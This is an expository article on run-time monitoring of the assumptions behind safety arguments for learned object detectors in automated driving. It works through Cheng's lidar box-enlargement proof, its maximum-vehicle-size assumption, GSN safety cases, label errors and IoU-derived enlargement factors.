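# Run-time monitoring of the assumptions behind safety arguments for learned perception

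## Safety arguments for learned detectors and the assumptions left to run time

Run-time monitoring of assumptions means checking, while a system operates, whether the statements that its safety argument takes as true still hold. Any machine that relies on a learned model to find the objects around it needs such monitoring, and automated driving is the main case. Engineers can test the model extensively and even prove theorems about it, but the tests and proofs depend on assumptions about traffic, weather and the model's outputs that may stop being true once the vehicle is on the road.

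Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, studied a neural network that finds cars in lidar data, the points a laser scanner measures around a vehicle. The network outputs a rectangle for each car, but the rectangle never fits perfectly. Cheng proved that enlarging it by a certain amount makes it cover the whole car as annotators marked it, for every training example on which the network's error stays within a set tolerance. The tolerance on length and width is proportional to the vehicle's size, so larger vehicles need more enlargement, and a fixed amount suffices only up to some maximum size. Cheng gave 6 metres by 2.5 metres as an example and added that these assumptions "shall be monitored in run-time". A city bus is about twice that long, so it violates the size assumption and the theorem does not apply to it.

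### Boxes, labels and the planner

An object detector is a learned model that takes sensor data, such as a camera image or a lidar point cloud, and returns a bounding box, a class such as "car" or "stop sign", and a confidence score for each object it finds. A camera detector gives its boxes in pixels. Cheng's lidar detector works in a bird's-eye view, and its boxes have a length and width in metres and a heading.

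To train a detector, engineers collect recordings and have people draw a box around every object. This box is the label, also called the "ground truth", although an annotator can draw it too tight. The predicted box, the label and the true extent (the space the object occupies) can therefore all differ.

The usual measure of how well a predicted box fits its label is intersection over union, or IoU:

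IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. It can mislead as a measure of safety, as Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) pointed out for pedestrian detection in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. Viewed from above, a parked car might be 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. A predicted box of the right width that stops half a metre short of the rear bumper has an IoU of 4.0/4.5, about 0.89. A box of 6 by 2.4 metres centred on the car has an IoU of 8.1/14.4, about 0.56. The first box scores far higher, but it is the dangerous one because it leaves part of the car uncovered.

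A box that misses part of an object is dangerous because the motion planner computes the vehicle's path from the boxes, and any part of an object outside its box "can be viewed as an empty space" (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022, *Unaligned but Safe*). Many planners keep a fixed distance, the planner buffer, from every box. With a buffer of 30 centimetres, the tight box in the example still leaves 20 centimetres of the car in space treated as free. Cheng's specification assumes that the collision-avoidance algorithm relies fully on the detector, so no later component would correct the mistake.

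Cheng and colleagues therefore define a pedestrian detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. Safe driving requires slightly more, because the box that reaches the planner must cover the object itself. The simple way to achieve this property, called containment, is to enlarge every predicted box before the planner receives it. Schuster and colleagues calculated how much to enlarge a camera detector's boxes when its IoU never falls below a given value. Once they counted the planner's buffer as part of the coverage, their guarantee also depended on a maximum object width.

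Enlarging the boxes may make a vehicle brake for space that is free. Cheng treats ghost objects as a performance issue in highly automated driving, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) counts an unnecessary stop as a hazard, since the car behind may hit the stopped vehicle. On this view, making the boxes huge is not an acceptable way to ensure containment, and the size limit has to be estimated carefully.

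### The safety case and its diagram

A theorem about boxes is only one piece of evidence that a car is safe. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Standards and regulators in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases. There are now methods for building them for learned components, such as the AMLAS process of Paterson and colleagues, and complete published examples. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

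Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. A goal is a claim. A solution refers to an item of evidence, and a strategy describes the reasoning that leads from sub-goals to the goal above them. Context fixes the scope of a claim. An assumption is an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A small argument for a detector like Cheng's could have five nodes:

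| Node | Text | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | In the operational design domain, every enlarged box covers its vehicle | Top claim |
| Context C1 | Operational design domain: motorways, daylight, at most light rain | Attached to G1 |
| Assumption A1 | No vehicle is longer than 6 m or wider than 2.5 m | Attached to G1 |
| Goal G2 | On the test data, every enlarged box contains its label | Supports G1 |
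| Solution Sn1 | Report of the test results | Supports G2 |

A strategy node between G1 and G2, with text such as "argument from results on representative data", would describe the inference without changing it.

The operational design domain (ODD) in C1 is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, light and speed, for which engineers designed the system. The idea comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for learned components in aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that leaving the ODD does not necessarily cause an accident. However, it removes the support for G1, because that claim applies only within the context set by C1.

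A1 affects the argument in a similar way. Under the standard, an assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath that goal, so a single vehicle longer than A1 assumes puts G1 in doubt, however good the test report is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that safety cases show such dependencies explicitly and that operational records be used to strengthen or invalidate individual claims.

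A safety argument set out as a diagram can still be invalid, and some of its assumptions may be missing from the diagram. Cheng and colleagues showed this with a pedestrian detector whose boxes they enlarged by a factor of 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height. Their diagram supported the claim that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian with two premises: the enlarged boxes covered every label in the training data, and the training data were a faithful approximation of the ODD. They translated the argument into logic and tried to derive the claim with a theorem prover. The derivation failed, even though they had taken "faithful approximation" to mean that whatever the detector does on all the training data it also does throughout the ODD. Two premises were missing. One was the trivial rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The other was that each label contains its pedestrian,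 which depends on the annotators' work and may be false. The five-node argument above has the same gap between G2 and G1.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the general form of the dependence. A proof establishes a property of a model together with data gathered at design time. The property carries over to the real system in its real environment only if the assumptions hold:

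(guarantee proved for the model and its data) ∧ (assumptions true) ⇒ (guarantee true of the real system)

They require an assumption to be falsifiable, which rules out statements like "the environment behaves reasonably". A limit of 6 metres meets this requirement. They surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and found 423 assumptions. Only 8.5% of the category tags they assigned concerned sensing or perception. They read this as a sign that authors leave such assumptions unstated, which is plausible because many of the systems depend on sensors.

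### Why testing cannot settle all of them

Some assumptions need no monitor, such as the covering rule, which is mathematics, and the labels, which auditors can inspect before release. *Monitoring RAS operation*, the University of York's guidance on robotic and autonomous systems (RAS), offers the workable criterion of monitoring whatever must hold for the system to count as safe and may become invalid during operation.

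Many assumptions about perception meet that criterion because the environment is open, meaning that nobody can list in advance everything the sensors will encounter. Paterson and colleagues describe a stop sign detector and name six features that might affect it: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Three or four levels for each give 1,728 combinations, even without varying the road, the traffic or the camera. They conclude that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real systems. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add that some uncertainties are unknown during development, so a longer list would not solve the problem.

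The environment also changes, so an assumption that was true at approval can become false later, and use of the system can reveal this. Paterson and colleagues describe a case in which use of an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis revealed hazardous conditions that the design-stage analysis had not identified, and the developers had to re-evaluate that analysis.

The vehicle also cannot compute its own detection error on the road. During testing, a program can compare each predicted box with the box an annotator drew, but as Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) stress in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, there is no annotator on the road. When the network in Cheng's design outputs two overlapping boxes for one car, the software cannot tell which is right, so it keeps a box large enough to contain both.

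A run-time monitor is a component or procedure that checks during operation whether an assumption or requirement still holds. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), each monitored condition should have a specified signal, how often the monitor reads it, the threshold at which the assumption counts as lost, the response and its deadline, and a person or body responsible for resolving the event. Choosing the signal is the hard part, and the choice depends on what the assumption is about.

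### Four kinds of assumption

A monitor can check an assumption about the detector's outputs exactly, because the software already holds the predicted numbers. Checking that "no predicted length exceeds 6 metres", for example, takes one comparison per box. Barring a programming or hardware fault, the monitor reports every violation and raises no false alarms. Cheng's limit, read literally, is an assumption of this kind, because the formula restricts the predicted length and width, and the monitor is to look for predictions that generate larger boxes. Dario and colleagues class checks for abnormal box sizes and locations, and for objects that vanish between frames, as monitors of a model's behaviour.

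"No vehicle is longer than 6 metres" is an assumption about the world, while "no predicted length exceeds 6 metres" is an assumption about the detector's output, which is only an estimate of the world. Cheng's wording shifts between the two. Suppose that a detector trained on cars meets a 12-metre bus and outputs a box 5.5 metres long around its rear half. The output assumption holds, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the box leaves out the front half of the bus. Conversely, if the detector predicts a length of 6.3 metres for a 4.5-metre car, the output assumption fails while the world assumption is true. To check real lengths, the vehicle needs other evidence, such as a second sensor or a track of the object over several seconds, and each of these has its own errors. The problem is hard to remove because, as Dario and colleagues explain, conventional safety monitors work well when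 instruments can measure the state of the environment, but engineers use neural networks for vision because no straightforward alternative exists.

A camera detector may need a minimum light level, the York guidance's own example, or rain no heavier than the rain in its training data. A running system can often check such conditions using a light sensor, the brightness and contrast of the image, or a weather report, but these measurements do not always show whether a condition is met. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that it may be uncertain whether a condition such as rain or night applies, while monitors typically report only "violated" or "not violated". Limits on the weather may also fail to match the limits on image properties that affect the network's performance. Another approach is to look for out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested the detector.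 According to work that Dario and colleagues review, this is at best a rough proxy for error, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one.

Inferring G1 from G2 assumes that a detector that performs well on test data will perform equally well on the road. Rahman and colleagues trace the weakness of this assumption to the ordinary practice of splitting one dataset into training and test parts, so that the test provides little evidence about performance on data from elsewhere. Li and colleagues formulate a common version of the assumption as "no distribution shift", meaning that observations in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the design-time data. A single frame can hardly refute a statement about a distribution, so a monitor has to gather many frames and test them together. It can also look for symptoms of error, such as an object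 that appears in one camera of a stereo pair but not the other. Some research groups train an auxiliary network to predict the detector's accuracy over a sliding window of images, but that network is also learned, so its own accuracy on test data has to hold on the road too.

Carry-over also connects a predicted length to a real one. Where the network's error stays within Cheng's tolerance, the predicted and labelled lengths differ by at most a known factor, so a bound on the predicted length also bounds the labelled one. Cheng can confirm that the error stays within this tolerance on training data, where labels exist, but nobody can confirm it frame by frame on the road. There, the 6-metre check bounds the length of real vehicles only if the detector is as accurate as it was in training, and the check does not test that accuracy.

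## How a maximum vehicle size enters a proof about lidar detection

Cheng's proof is short and geometric, and most of it holds for a vehicle of any size. The limit of 6 by 2.5 metres is needed in only one step, which replaces a formula that depends on each predicted box with a fixed number. The tolerances that engineers choose when they train the network determine how badly that number fails for vehicles beyond the limit.

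### Seven numbers per cell

Cheng starts from PIXOR, a lidar detector that Yang, Luo and Urtasun presented in *PIXOR* (2019). In the version they tested on KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings, software lays a grid of 10-centimetre squares over an area 70 metres long and 80 metres wide in front of the vehicle. For each square it records the heights at which the laser hit something and how strongly the surface reflected the light. From this the network computes a coarser map of 200 by 175 cells, each 40 centimetres square, with seven numbers per cell:

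| Output | Meaning | Tolerance in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p | Confidence that the cell belongs to a vehicle | Small enough that p still passes the detection threshold |
| cos θ, sin θ | The vehicle's heading | 0.12 each, which allows an error of almost 10 degrees |
| dx, dy | Offset from the cell to the vehicle's centre | 0.1 m each |
| log w, log l | The vehicle's width and length | 0.02 each |

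A car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers about 50 cells, and each can produce its own box. The software discards cells whose confidence is below a threshold, converts the others into boxes and then has to reduce the overlapping boxes to one.

PIXOR's boxes are much better for nearby cars than for distant ones. Yang and colleagues counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the label was at least 0.7. By that standard, PIXOR's average precision, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of cars found, was 88% within 30 metres, 60% between 30 and 50 metres, and 22% between 50 and 70 metres. A distant car reflects few laser points, so the network has little data to work with.

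Cheng's safety specification divides the space around the vehicle by criticality, taking into account what the other components can do, and the required quality varies between areas. The critical area has separate criteria for how well the boxes fit, how robust they are to perturbation, and how many vehicles in the training data the detector may miss. Suppose engineers set the size of this area by stopping distance. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 72 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before the brakes act, so the critical area would already extend into the range where PIXOR's average precision was 60%.

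### A loss that can reach zero

A loss is the number that training is designed to minimize. For the six geometric outputs, PIXOR's original loss is half the squared error for small errors and grows linearly with the error for large ones. It is zero only when the prediction is perfect. A low average loss therefore means that the boxes are generally close to their labels, but it puts no useful bound on the error of any particular box.

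For the critical area, Cheng builds a loss from the distance between an output v and an interval from a to b:

dist(v, a, b) = a − v if v < a
dist(v, a, b) = 0 if a ≤ v ≤ b
dist(v, a, b) = v − b if v > b

At a cell that belongs to a vehicle, each output's interval runs from its label minus the tolerance to its label plus the tolerance, and the loss is the sum of the seven outputs' distances from their intervals. If the labelled offset dx is 0.80 metres and the tolerance is 0.1 metres, a prediction of 0.87 adds nothing to the loss and a prediction of 0.95 adds 0.05. No distance can be negative, so the loss is zero only if all seven outputs lie within their tolerances. This condition is a premise of the proof, and engineers can check it for each labelled example.

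The tolerances on cos θ and sin θ must be converted into a tolerance on the angle. PIXOR recovers the heading from the two outputs with the arctangent. If each output is off by at most 0.12, the predicted point lies within √(0.12² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.17 of the correct point on the unit circle, and the heading is off by at most arcsin 0.17, or about 9.8 degrees. The example below rounds this up to 10 degrees.

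Two conventions can distort the tolerances. Yang and colleagues rescale the six geometric targets before training so that each has mean zero and variance one. To convert a tolerance of 0.1 on a rescaled offset to metres, engineers must multiply it by the standard deviation used in the rescaling. The base of the logarithm also matters. Cheng's formulas use base 10, so a tolerance of 0.02 allows a size error of 4.7% (10^0.02 ≈ 1.047). Numerical software usually computes natural logarithms, for which the same tolerance allows only 2.0%. Using the base-10 formulas with a natural-log tolerance makes the boxes larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

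### Lemma 1: from zero loss to a covering box

Cheng's Lemma 1 concerns a labelled vehicle and a cell at which the loss is zero. It gives an enlargement that makes the box predicted at that cell contain the labelled box. Let l and w be the predicted length and width, δ the tolerance on both logarithms, κ the largest heading error, and δx and δy the tolerances on the offsets. The enlargement has three parts:

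d = √(δx² + δy²)

e_l = largest value, for α from 0 to κ, of ½ · [10^δ · (l cos α + w sin α) − l]

e_w = largest value, for α from 0 to κ, of ½ · [10^δ · (l sin α + w cos α) − w]

The software moves the front and rear edges of the box outwards by d + e_l each, and the left and right edges by d + e_w each.

The proof first accounts for displacement between the predicted and labelled centres. They differ by at most δx along one axis and δy along the other, so they are at most d apart. If a box would contain the label with the centres aligned, moving every edge outwards by a further d ensures that it contains the label for any displacement within these bounds. It remains to prove the case in which the centres coincide.

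The rest comes from scaling and rotation. If the loss is zero, the labelled length is at most 10^δ · l and the labelled width at most 10^δ · w. In the worst case, the label has both maximum dimensions and is turned by an angle α relative to the prediction. A rectangle of length L and width W, turned by α, fits exactly into an unturned rectangle of length L cos α + W sin α and width L sin α + W cos α. Inserting the maximum dimensions and subtracting the predicted ones shows how much too short or too narrow the predicted box is. Half of this amount is added on each side, which explains the factor ½. The actual heading error is unknown, so the formulas use the worst angle up to κ.

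This argument would hold for any source of boxes whose errors stay within the tolerances, including radar or manual measurement, because nothing in it refers to lidar or neural networks.

### Where 6 metres comes in

The displacement part d is the same for every vehicle, but e_l and e_w depend on the predicted l and w. A designer who wants one fixed enlargement for all boxes has to evaluate the formulas for the largest l and w that can occur, which requires an upper limit, such as Cheng's 6 by 2.5 metres.

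With the tolerances in the table above, d is 0.14 metres. For a prediction of 6 by 2.5 metres, the worst heading error is the full 10 degrees, and the other two parts are:

e_l = ½ · [1.047 · (6 · 0.985 + 2.5 · 0.174) − 6] ≈ 0.32 m

e_w = ½ · [1.047 · (6 · 0.174 + 2.5 · 0.985) − 2.5] ≈ 0.58 m

The same calculation for a typical car and for a bus gives:

| Predicted box | e_l | e_w | Total at each end | Total on each side | Enlarged box |
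|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 1.8 m | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.38 m | 0.58 m | 5.3 × 3.0 m |
| 6 × 2.5 m | 0.32 m | 0.58 m | 0.46 m | 0.73 m | 6.9 × 4.0 m |
| 12 × 2.55 m | 0.42 m | 1.13 m | 0.56 m | 1.27 m | 13.1 × 5.1 m |

If the designer fixes the enlargement at the values for 6 by 2.5 metres, a predicted bus gets 0.73 metres on each side, but the lemma requires 1.27. The shortfall is 55 centimetres on each side and 10 centimetres at each end. A planner buffer of 30 centimetres, as in the earlier example, would not cover the shortfall on the sides.

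A longer vehicle mainly needs a wider box because rotation moves its ends sideways. When a box turns by 10 degrees about its centre, the ends of a 6-metre vehicle move by about half a metre, and those of a 12-metre vehicle by about a metre. Each extra metre of predicted length adds 9 centimetres to e_w but less than 2 centimetres to e_l. A size limit in this proof therefore mainly limits how far an error in heading can swing the end of a vehicle out of its box.

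The fixed enlargement can still be large enough for a bus, because the lemma covers the worst case. If the size error is at its limit of 4.7%, the fixed e_w is enough for the bus at heading errors up to about 4.8 degrees, and the fixed e_l at heading errors up to about 1.8 degrees. The box may still cover a vehicle above the maximum size, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

Inserting the maximum size gives the largest enlargement only if the enlargement grows with size. For e_w this is always true of the length, since a longer vehicle adds to the term with the sine. For the effect of length on e_l, and of width on e_w, it is certain if

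10^δ · cos κ ≥ 1

In the example the product is 1.047 · 0.985 ≈ 1.03, so the condition holds. It would fail if engineers tightened δ below about 0.0067 and left κ at 10 degrees, or if they kept δ at 0.02 and allowed heading errors above about 17 degrees. With δ = 0.005 and κ = 10 degrees, a box 4.5 metres long and 2.5 metres wide needs an e_l of 0.211 metres, but a 6-metre box of the same width needs only 0.208. A proof that inserts only the maximum size would therefore be wrong for these tolerances, although the difference of a few millimetres would hardly matter on the road. Taking the largest enlargement over the whole range of permitted sizes corrects the proof, but the range then needs a lower limit as well.

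The limit applies to a vehicle's predicted size, so it is not enough to assume that real vehicles stay within the same limit. A vehicle labelled as exactly 6 metres long can have a predicted length of up to 6.28 metres with zero loss. To ensure that no prediction within tolerance exceeds 6 metres, engineers would have to assume that no labelled vehicle is longer than 5.73 metres. Alternatively, they could keep 6 metres as the limit for vehicles and use 6.28 metres in the formulas.

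A designer could also drop the fixed value and have the software evaluate the two formulas for every box, since it already holds l and w and the extra computation is negligible. A predicted bus would get its 1.27 metres on each side, an ordinary car would get less than it does now, and Lemma 1 would hold without any maximum size. The premise of zero loss would remain, however, and it is least plausible for vehicles that are rare in the training data. One argument for a constant is that a single number is easier to write into a contract than a margin that changes with every box. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that separate companies often develop the detector and the planner, which makes it difficult to agree on buffers.

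Scaling every box by a fixed factor, as Schuster and colleagues do for camera images, would still require a limit, because the factor needed depends on the box's ratio of length to width. Before displacement, the width has to grow by a factor of 1.47 for the 6-metre box and 1.89 for the bus. The designer would have to assume a maximum ratio instead of a maximum length.

### Merging boxes instead of discarding them

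Lemma 1 applies to the box from one particular cell, but a detector usually produces boxes from many cells for the same vehicle. Detectors, including PIXOR, commonly reduce these with non-max suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats with the boxes that remain.

Non-max-suppression can break the guarantee. Suppose that one cell on a car has a confidence of 0.85 and zero loss, while its neighbour has a confidence of 0.95 and a box that stops 80 centimetres short of the rear bumper. Non-max-suppression keeps the neighbour's box and deletes the only one that the lemma covers. Confidence is the network's score for whether a vehicle is present, so it can be high even when the box has the wrong length.

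PIXOR's training makes such neighbours likely. Yang and colleagues found that cells near the edge of a vehicle disturbed training, so they left out every cell between a copy of the label shrunk to 0.3 times its size and one enlarged to 1.2 times. Average precision rose from 71.1% to 74.5%. On a car of 4.5 by 1.8 metres, only about five of the 50 cells it covers lie inside the smaller copy. The others can still produce boxes when the detector is in use, although training never corrected those boxes.

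In Cheng's design, the software instead keeps a box that contains all the overlapping ones, a step called non-max-inclusion. A box then disappears only if a larger one takes its place, so the enlarged box of a zero-loss cell always remains covered. The overlap threshold no longer affects containment. If it is high, the software passes several boxes for one vehicle to the planner, which avoids each of them.

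The order of merging and enlarging matters if the merged box can have its own heading. Suppose the software merges first, and the zero-loss box is turned by 10 degrees relative to the merged box and touches its edge. Enlarging the merged box by the amounts for 6 by 2.5 metres then leaves a corner of the required area sticking out by about 7 centimetres. Enlarging each box before merging avoids this problem.

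Merging boxes reduces the space treated as free. A single stray box can stretch the merged box, and the software may join separate vehicles. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are parked side by side with a gap of 80 centimetres. If their boxes are enlarged by 0.73 metres on each side, they overlap with an IoU of about 0.11. A threshold of 0.3 would keep them separate, but a rule that merged any two overlapping boxes would turn a row of parked cars into one block. That block could be longer than 6 metres even though no single prediction is.

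### Lemma 2: small perturbations

Zero loss on a recorded example guarantees nothing about an almost identical one, such as a scan with slightly different reflections. Cheng's Lemma 2 extends the guarantee to such variations. The lemma covers a range of values around the network's features, which are the numbers it computes in an intermediate layer. Interval arithmetic carries this range through the remaining layers. For example, if one quantity lies between 2 and 3 and another between 5 and 7, their sum lies between 7 and 10. This gives a lower and an upper bound for each of the seven outputs. If both bounds lie within the tolerance for every output, the enlarged box contains the label for every variation in the range.

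It is hard to tell which real disturbances Lemma 2 covers, because a bound on an intermediate feature does not correspond in any simple way to wet paint or a missing laser point. Interval bounds also tend to widen with every layer, which may be one reason to start from an intermediate layer rather than from the input.

Later work applied interval bounds from the input onwards, but to much smaller networks. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) tested a runway detector for landing aircraft on 40 synthetic images of one airport, with slight changes in noise, brightness and contrast. The detector has six layers, compared with more than 20 in PIXOR, and they describe scalability as unsolved. They also verified a different property, that the IoU between the predicted box and the label never falls below 0.5. A box can satisfy this and still leave out nearly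 half the runway. Containment would have been easier to verify. For upright boxes it needs only four comparisons, one per edge, whereas IoU is nonlinear and they had to derive special bounds for it.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Training rarely brings the loss to zero on every example, so the first step is to count the vehicles in the training data that have a cell with zero loss. The lemma does not cover the others, and the specification has to treat them as acceptable misses or near misses.

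The proof does not cover new inputs either, and some measurements suggest that tolerances like those in the example are too optimistic for them. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, ran VoxelNeXt, a more recent lidar detector, on the validation set of Argoverse 2, a large public dataset. Its boxes were on average 0.46 metres from the labelled position, while the example allows 0.14 metres. The comparison is rough, because VoxelNeXt is a different network run on different data and its average includes distant objects outside any critical area. But a gap this large makes it unlikely that most new detections would have zero loss.

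Engineers can respond by allowing larger errors. With 0.5 metres for each offset, d rises from 0.14 to 0.71 metres, and the enlarged box for a 6-metre vehicle measures 8.1 by 5.1 metres. The planner then has to cope with large boxes, and a car that treats every van as 5 metres wide will find many roads blocked. Engineers can instead tighten the heading tolerance. Reducing it from 10 degrees to 3 lowers e_w from 0.58 to 0.22 metres for the 6-metre vehicle and from 1.13 to 0.39 metres for the bus, so the size limit matters much less. However, fewer examples will then have zero loss, so the lemma will cover less of the data unless the detector is made more accurate.

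The labels are another weak point, because the lemma ensures only that the box contains the label, not that it contains the vehicle. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second per turn, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 3 metres. If annotators fit the label to laser points from one moment and the dataset assigns it to another, the label is in the wrong place. Justo Miro and colleagues looked for this error in ten sequences from each of three datasets and found labels misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel. In the Argoverse 2 sequences, the standard deviation in that direction was about 0.45 metres, so in fast traffic label error alone can use up the 0.46 metres that the example adds at each end of a 6-metre vehicle. The researchers chose the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest traffic and excluded objects slower than 3 m/s, so the figure is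 too high for city streets and does not apply to parked cars.

There is little experimental evidence for the method as a whole. The preliminary evaluation in an appendix to Cheng's paper uses PIXOR code that Huang and Liu published as *Bird's Eye View Object Detection Algorithm for self-driving Cars*. They wrote it for a student team at the University of Toronto and describe it as an "ongoing attempt". Their sample detections come from a network they trained for ten passes through the data on a single graphics card. Tests on such code can show that the new loss and non-max-inclusion are workable, but they are a poor guide to how often a fully trained detector would reach zero loss, and the lemma's value depends on that frequency. PIXOR's own results do not measure how well it detects large vehicles, because Yang and colleagues ignored vans, trucks and trams when they scored it on KITTI.

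In later work, Liao and colleagues, who include some of the same people, also question whether safety requires full containment. They argue that a vehicle can hit only the sides of an object that face it. They require the predicted box to cover the object as seen from the vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. A 5.5-metre box around the rear half of a 12-metre bus violates containment, but it can satisfy this requirement for a car driving directly behind the bus. The box no longer satisfies it when the car pulls out to overtake and the uncovered front half comes into view. Under this requirement, the length limit therefore matters less in the common situation of following a long vehicle, but it still applies during overtaking.

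Liao and colleagues also built a loss from the share of the labelled box that the prediction covers. Unlike Cheng's loss, which penalises boxes that are too large as well as too small, theirs penalises only the uncovered part, so they had to add an ordinary accuracy loss to keep the boxes from growing without limit. A camera detector trained with both losses scored much higher on their safety measure than the same detector trained with the accuracy loss alone, at similar accuracy. Among the published detectors they compared, the more accurate ones were not always safer. Their analysis assumes perfect labels and a prediction for every object, and they leave open whether meeting the requirement makes the whole vehicle safer.

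## How a maximum vehicle width enters an argument about camera detection

A camera detector returns upright rectangles in pixels, with no heading and no length in metres, so the fixed margin in the lidar proof has no direct counterpart. Engineers can still enlarge each box by a factor without assuming anything about vehicle size. They need such an assumption when the planner provides part of the margin, because the planner keeps its distance in metres.

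### Factors measured on training data

Cheng and colleagues measured their factors on the training data. When a predicted box does not cover its pedestrian's label, a program calculates how much wider and taller the box must be to cover it. In their example of three predictions, one needs 1.9 times its width, another needs 1.8 times its width and 1.2 times its height, and the third needs no change. The largest ratio in each direction gives the factors 1.9 and 1.2, which the software applies to every box it predicts on the road.

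The original diagram has two premises: the enlarged boxes cover every training label (coverage of labels), and the detector behaves in the ODD as it did in training (carry-over). These premises do not imply the safety claim, that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian throughout the ODD. Cheng and colleagues used PVS, an interactive theorem prover that checks proof steps chosen by a person. PVS accepted the proof once they added the covering rule and the premise that every training label covers its pedestrian (sound labels).

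The proof fails without sound labels. If annotators draw every label around the torso and leave out an outstretched arm, an enlarged box can cover the label and still leave the arm outside, even when the detector behaves on the road exactly as it did in training. The safety claim is then false even though both premises of the original diagram are true.

This is a problem for methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument as a number. Many of them use Dempster-Shafer theory, which combines degrees of belief from several pieces of evidence. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence, and according to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), five of them used this theory or something similar. If engineers are fully confident of carry-over and of coverage of labels, such a calculation gives the safety claim a confidence of 100%, because it combines only the evidence in the diagram.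 Cheng and colleagues conclude that the result is only an upper bound. Strictly, it is an upper bound on the support the argument gives the claim, since the claim might also be true for reasons outside the argument.

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) states that confidence in a conclusion depends on the validity of the inference as well as on the premises. The method in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) therefore has engineers classify each reasoning step before they calculate confidence, for example as one that needs all its sub-claims or one that needs at least one of them. But an engineer who classified the original pedestrian argument as needing both its sub-claims would still calculate full confidence, unless a reviewer noticed the missing premise.

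Adding the premise about labels repairs the logic, but a single label that fails to cover its pedestrian makes the premise false. If each of 10,000 labels independently has a 99.9% chance of covering its pedestrian, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Labels in widely used datasets are probably less accurate than that. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) rechecked 97 KITTI validation images containing 566 boxes, adjusted 494 of the boxes to fit the visible object better, and added 430 new ones. Some of the adjusted boxes may have been too large, which does no harm here. A missing label is worse than a tight one, because an object with no label to compare the prediction with has no influence on the enlargement factor. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) gives examples of missing and misaligned boxes from four datasets. A more defensible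 premise would be that labels cover their objects to within some tolerance. Engineers could estimate the tolerance by relabelling a sample and then add it to the enlargement.

Carry-over is an even stronger assumption than sound labels. Cheng and colleagues call their version extremely strong and chose it to keep the example simple. Taken literally, it implies that the ODD contains only training images, which is not true of any road. The formula allows any function that assigns a box to an image, including one that assigns a small box to every training image and a large box to every other image. Every training image then has a small box, so carry-over implies that every image in the ODD has one too, and therefore that every image in the ODD is a training image. A realistic version would bound how often the detector does worse on the road than in training, and the conclusion would then be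 a probability instead of "always".

### A factor proved from IoU

Schuster and colleagues replaced the measured factor with a proved one. They asked how much a predicted box must grow about its centre to cover its label, if all that is known is that the IoU of the two boxes is at least some value α. The answer is

k = (2 − α) / α

The proof starts from the overlap of the two boxes, which is itself a rectangle. The union of the boxes is at least as large as the label, so

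area(overlap) / area(label) ≥ area(overlap) / area(union) ≥ α

The label's area is therefore at most 1/α times the overlap's. Since the label is at least as high as the overlap, it can be at most 1/α times as wide. Let x be the width of the overlap. In the worst case the label is x/α wide and the overlap lies flush with one side of it, so the whole difference, x/α − x, is on the other side. Enlarging about the centre moves both sides outwards equally, so the half-width of the overlap has to grow from x/2 to x/2 + x/α − x. The ratio of the two is

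k = (x/2 + x/α − x) / (x/2) = 2/α − 1 = (2 − α) / α

The same argument applies to the height, so enlarging the overlap by k covers the label. The software enlarges the predicted box instead, but that box contains the overlap and still does after both are enlarged by the same factor about their own centres. The enlarged prediction therefore covers the label too.

No smaller factor works in every case. If a label is 4 metres wide and a prediction of the same height covers only its left half, the IoU is 0.5, so k is 3. Tripling the 2-metre box about its centre makes it 6 metres wide. It then reaches exactly to the right edge of the label and takes up 2 metres of free space on the left.

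The formula also works in reverse. A designer willing to enlarge boxes by a factor k needs a detector whose IoU never falls below 2/(1 + k). A factor of 1.5 requires an IoU of at least 0.8. The factors 1.9 and 1.2 from the pedestrian illustration would require at least 0.91, because the smaller factor gives the stricter requirement.

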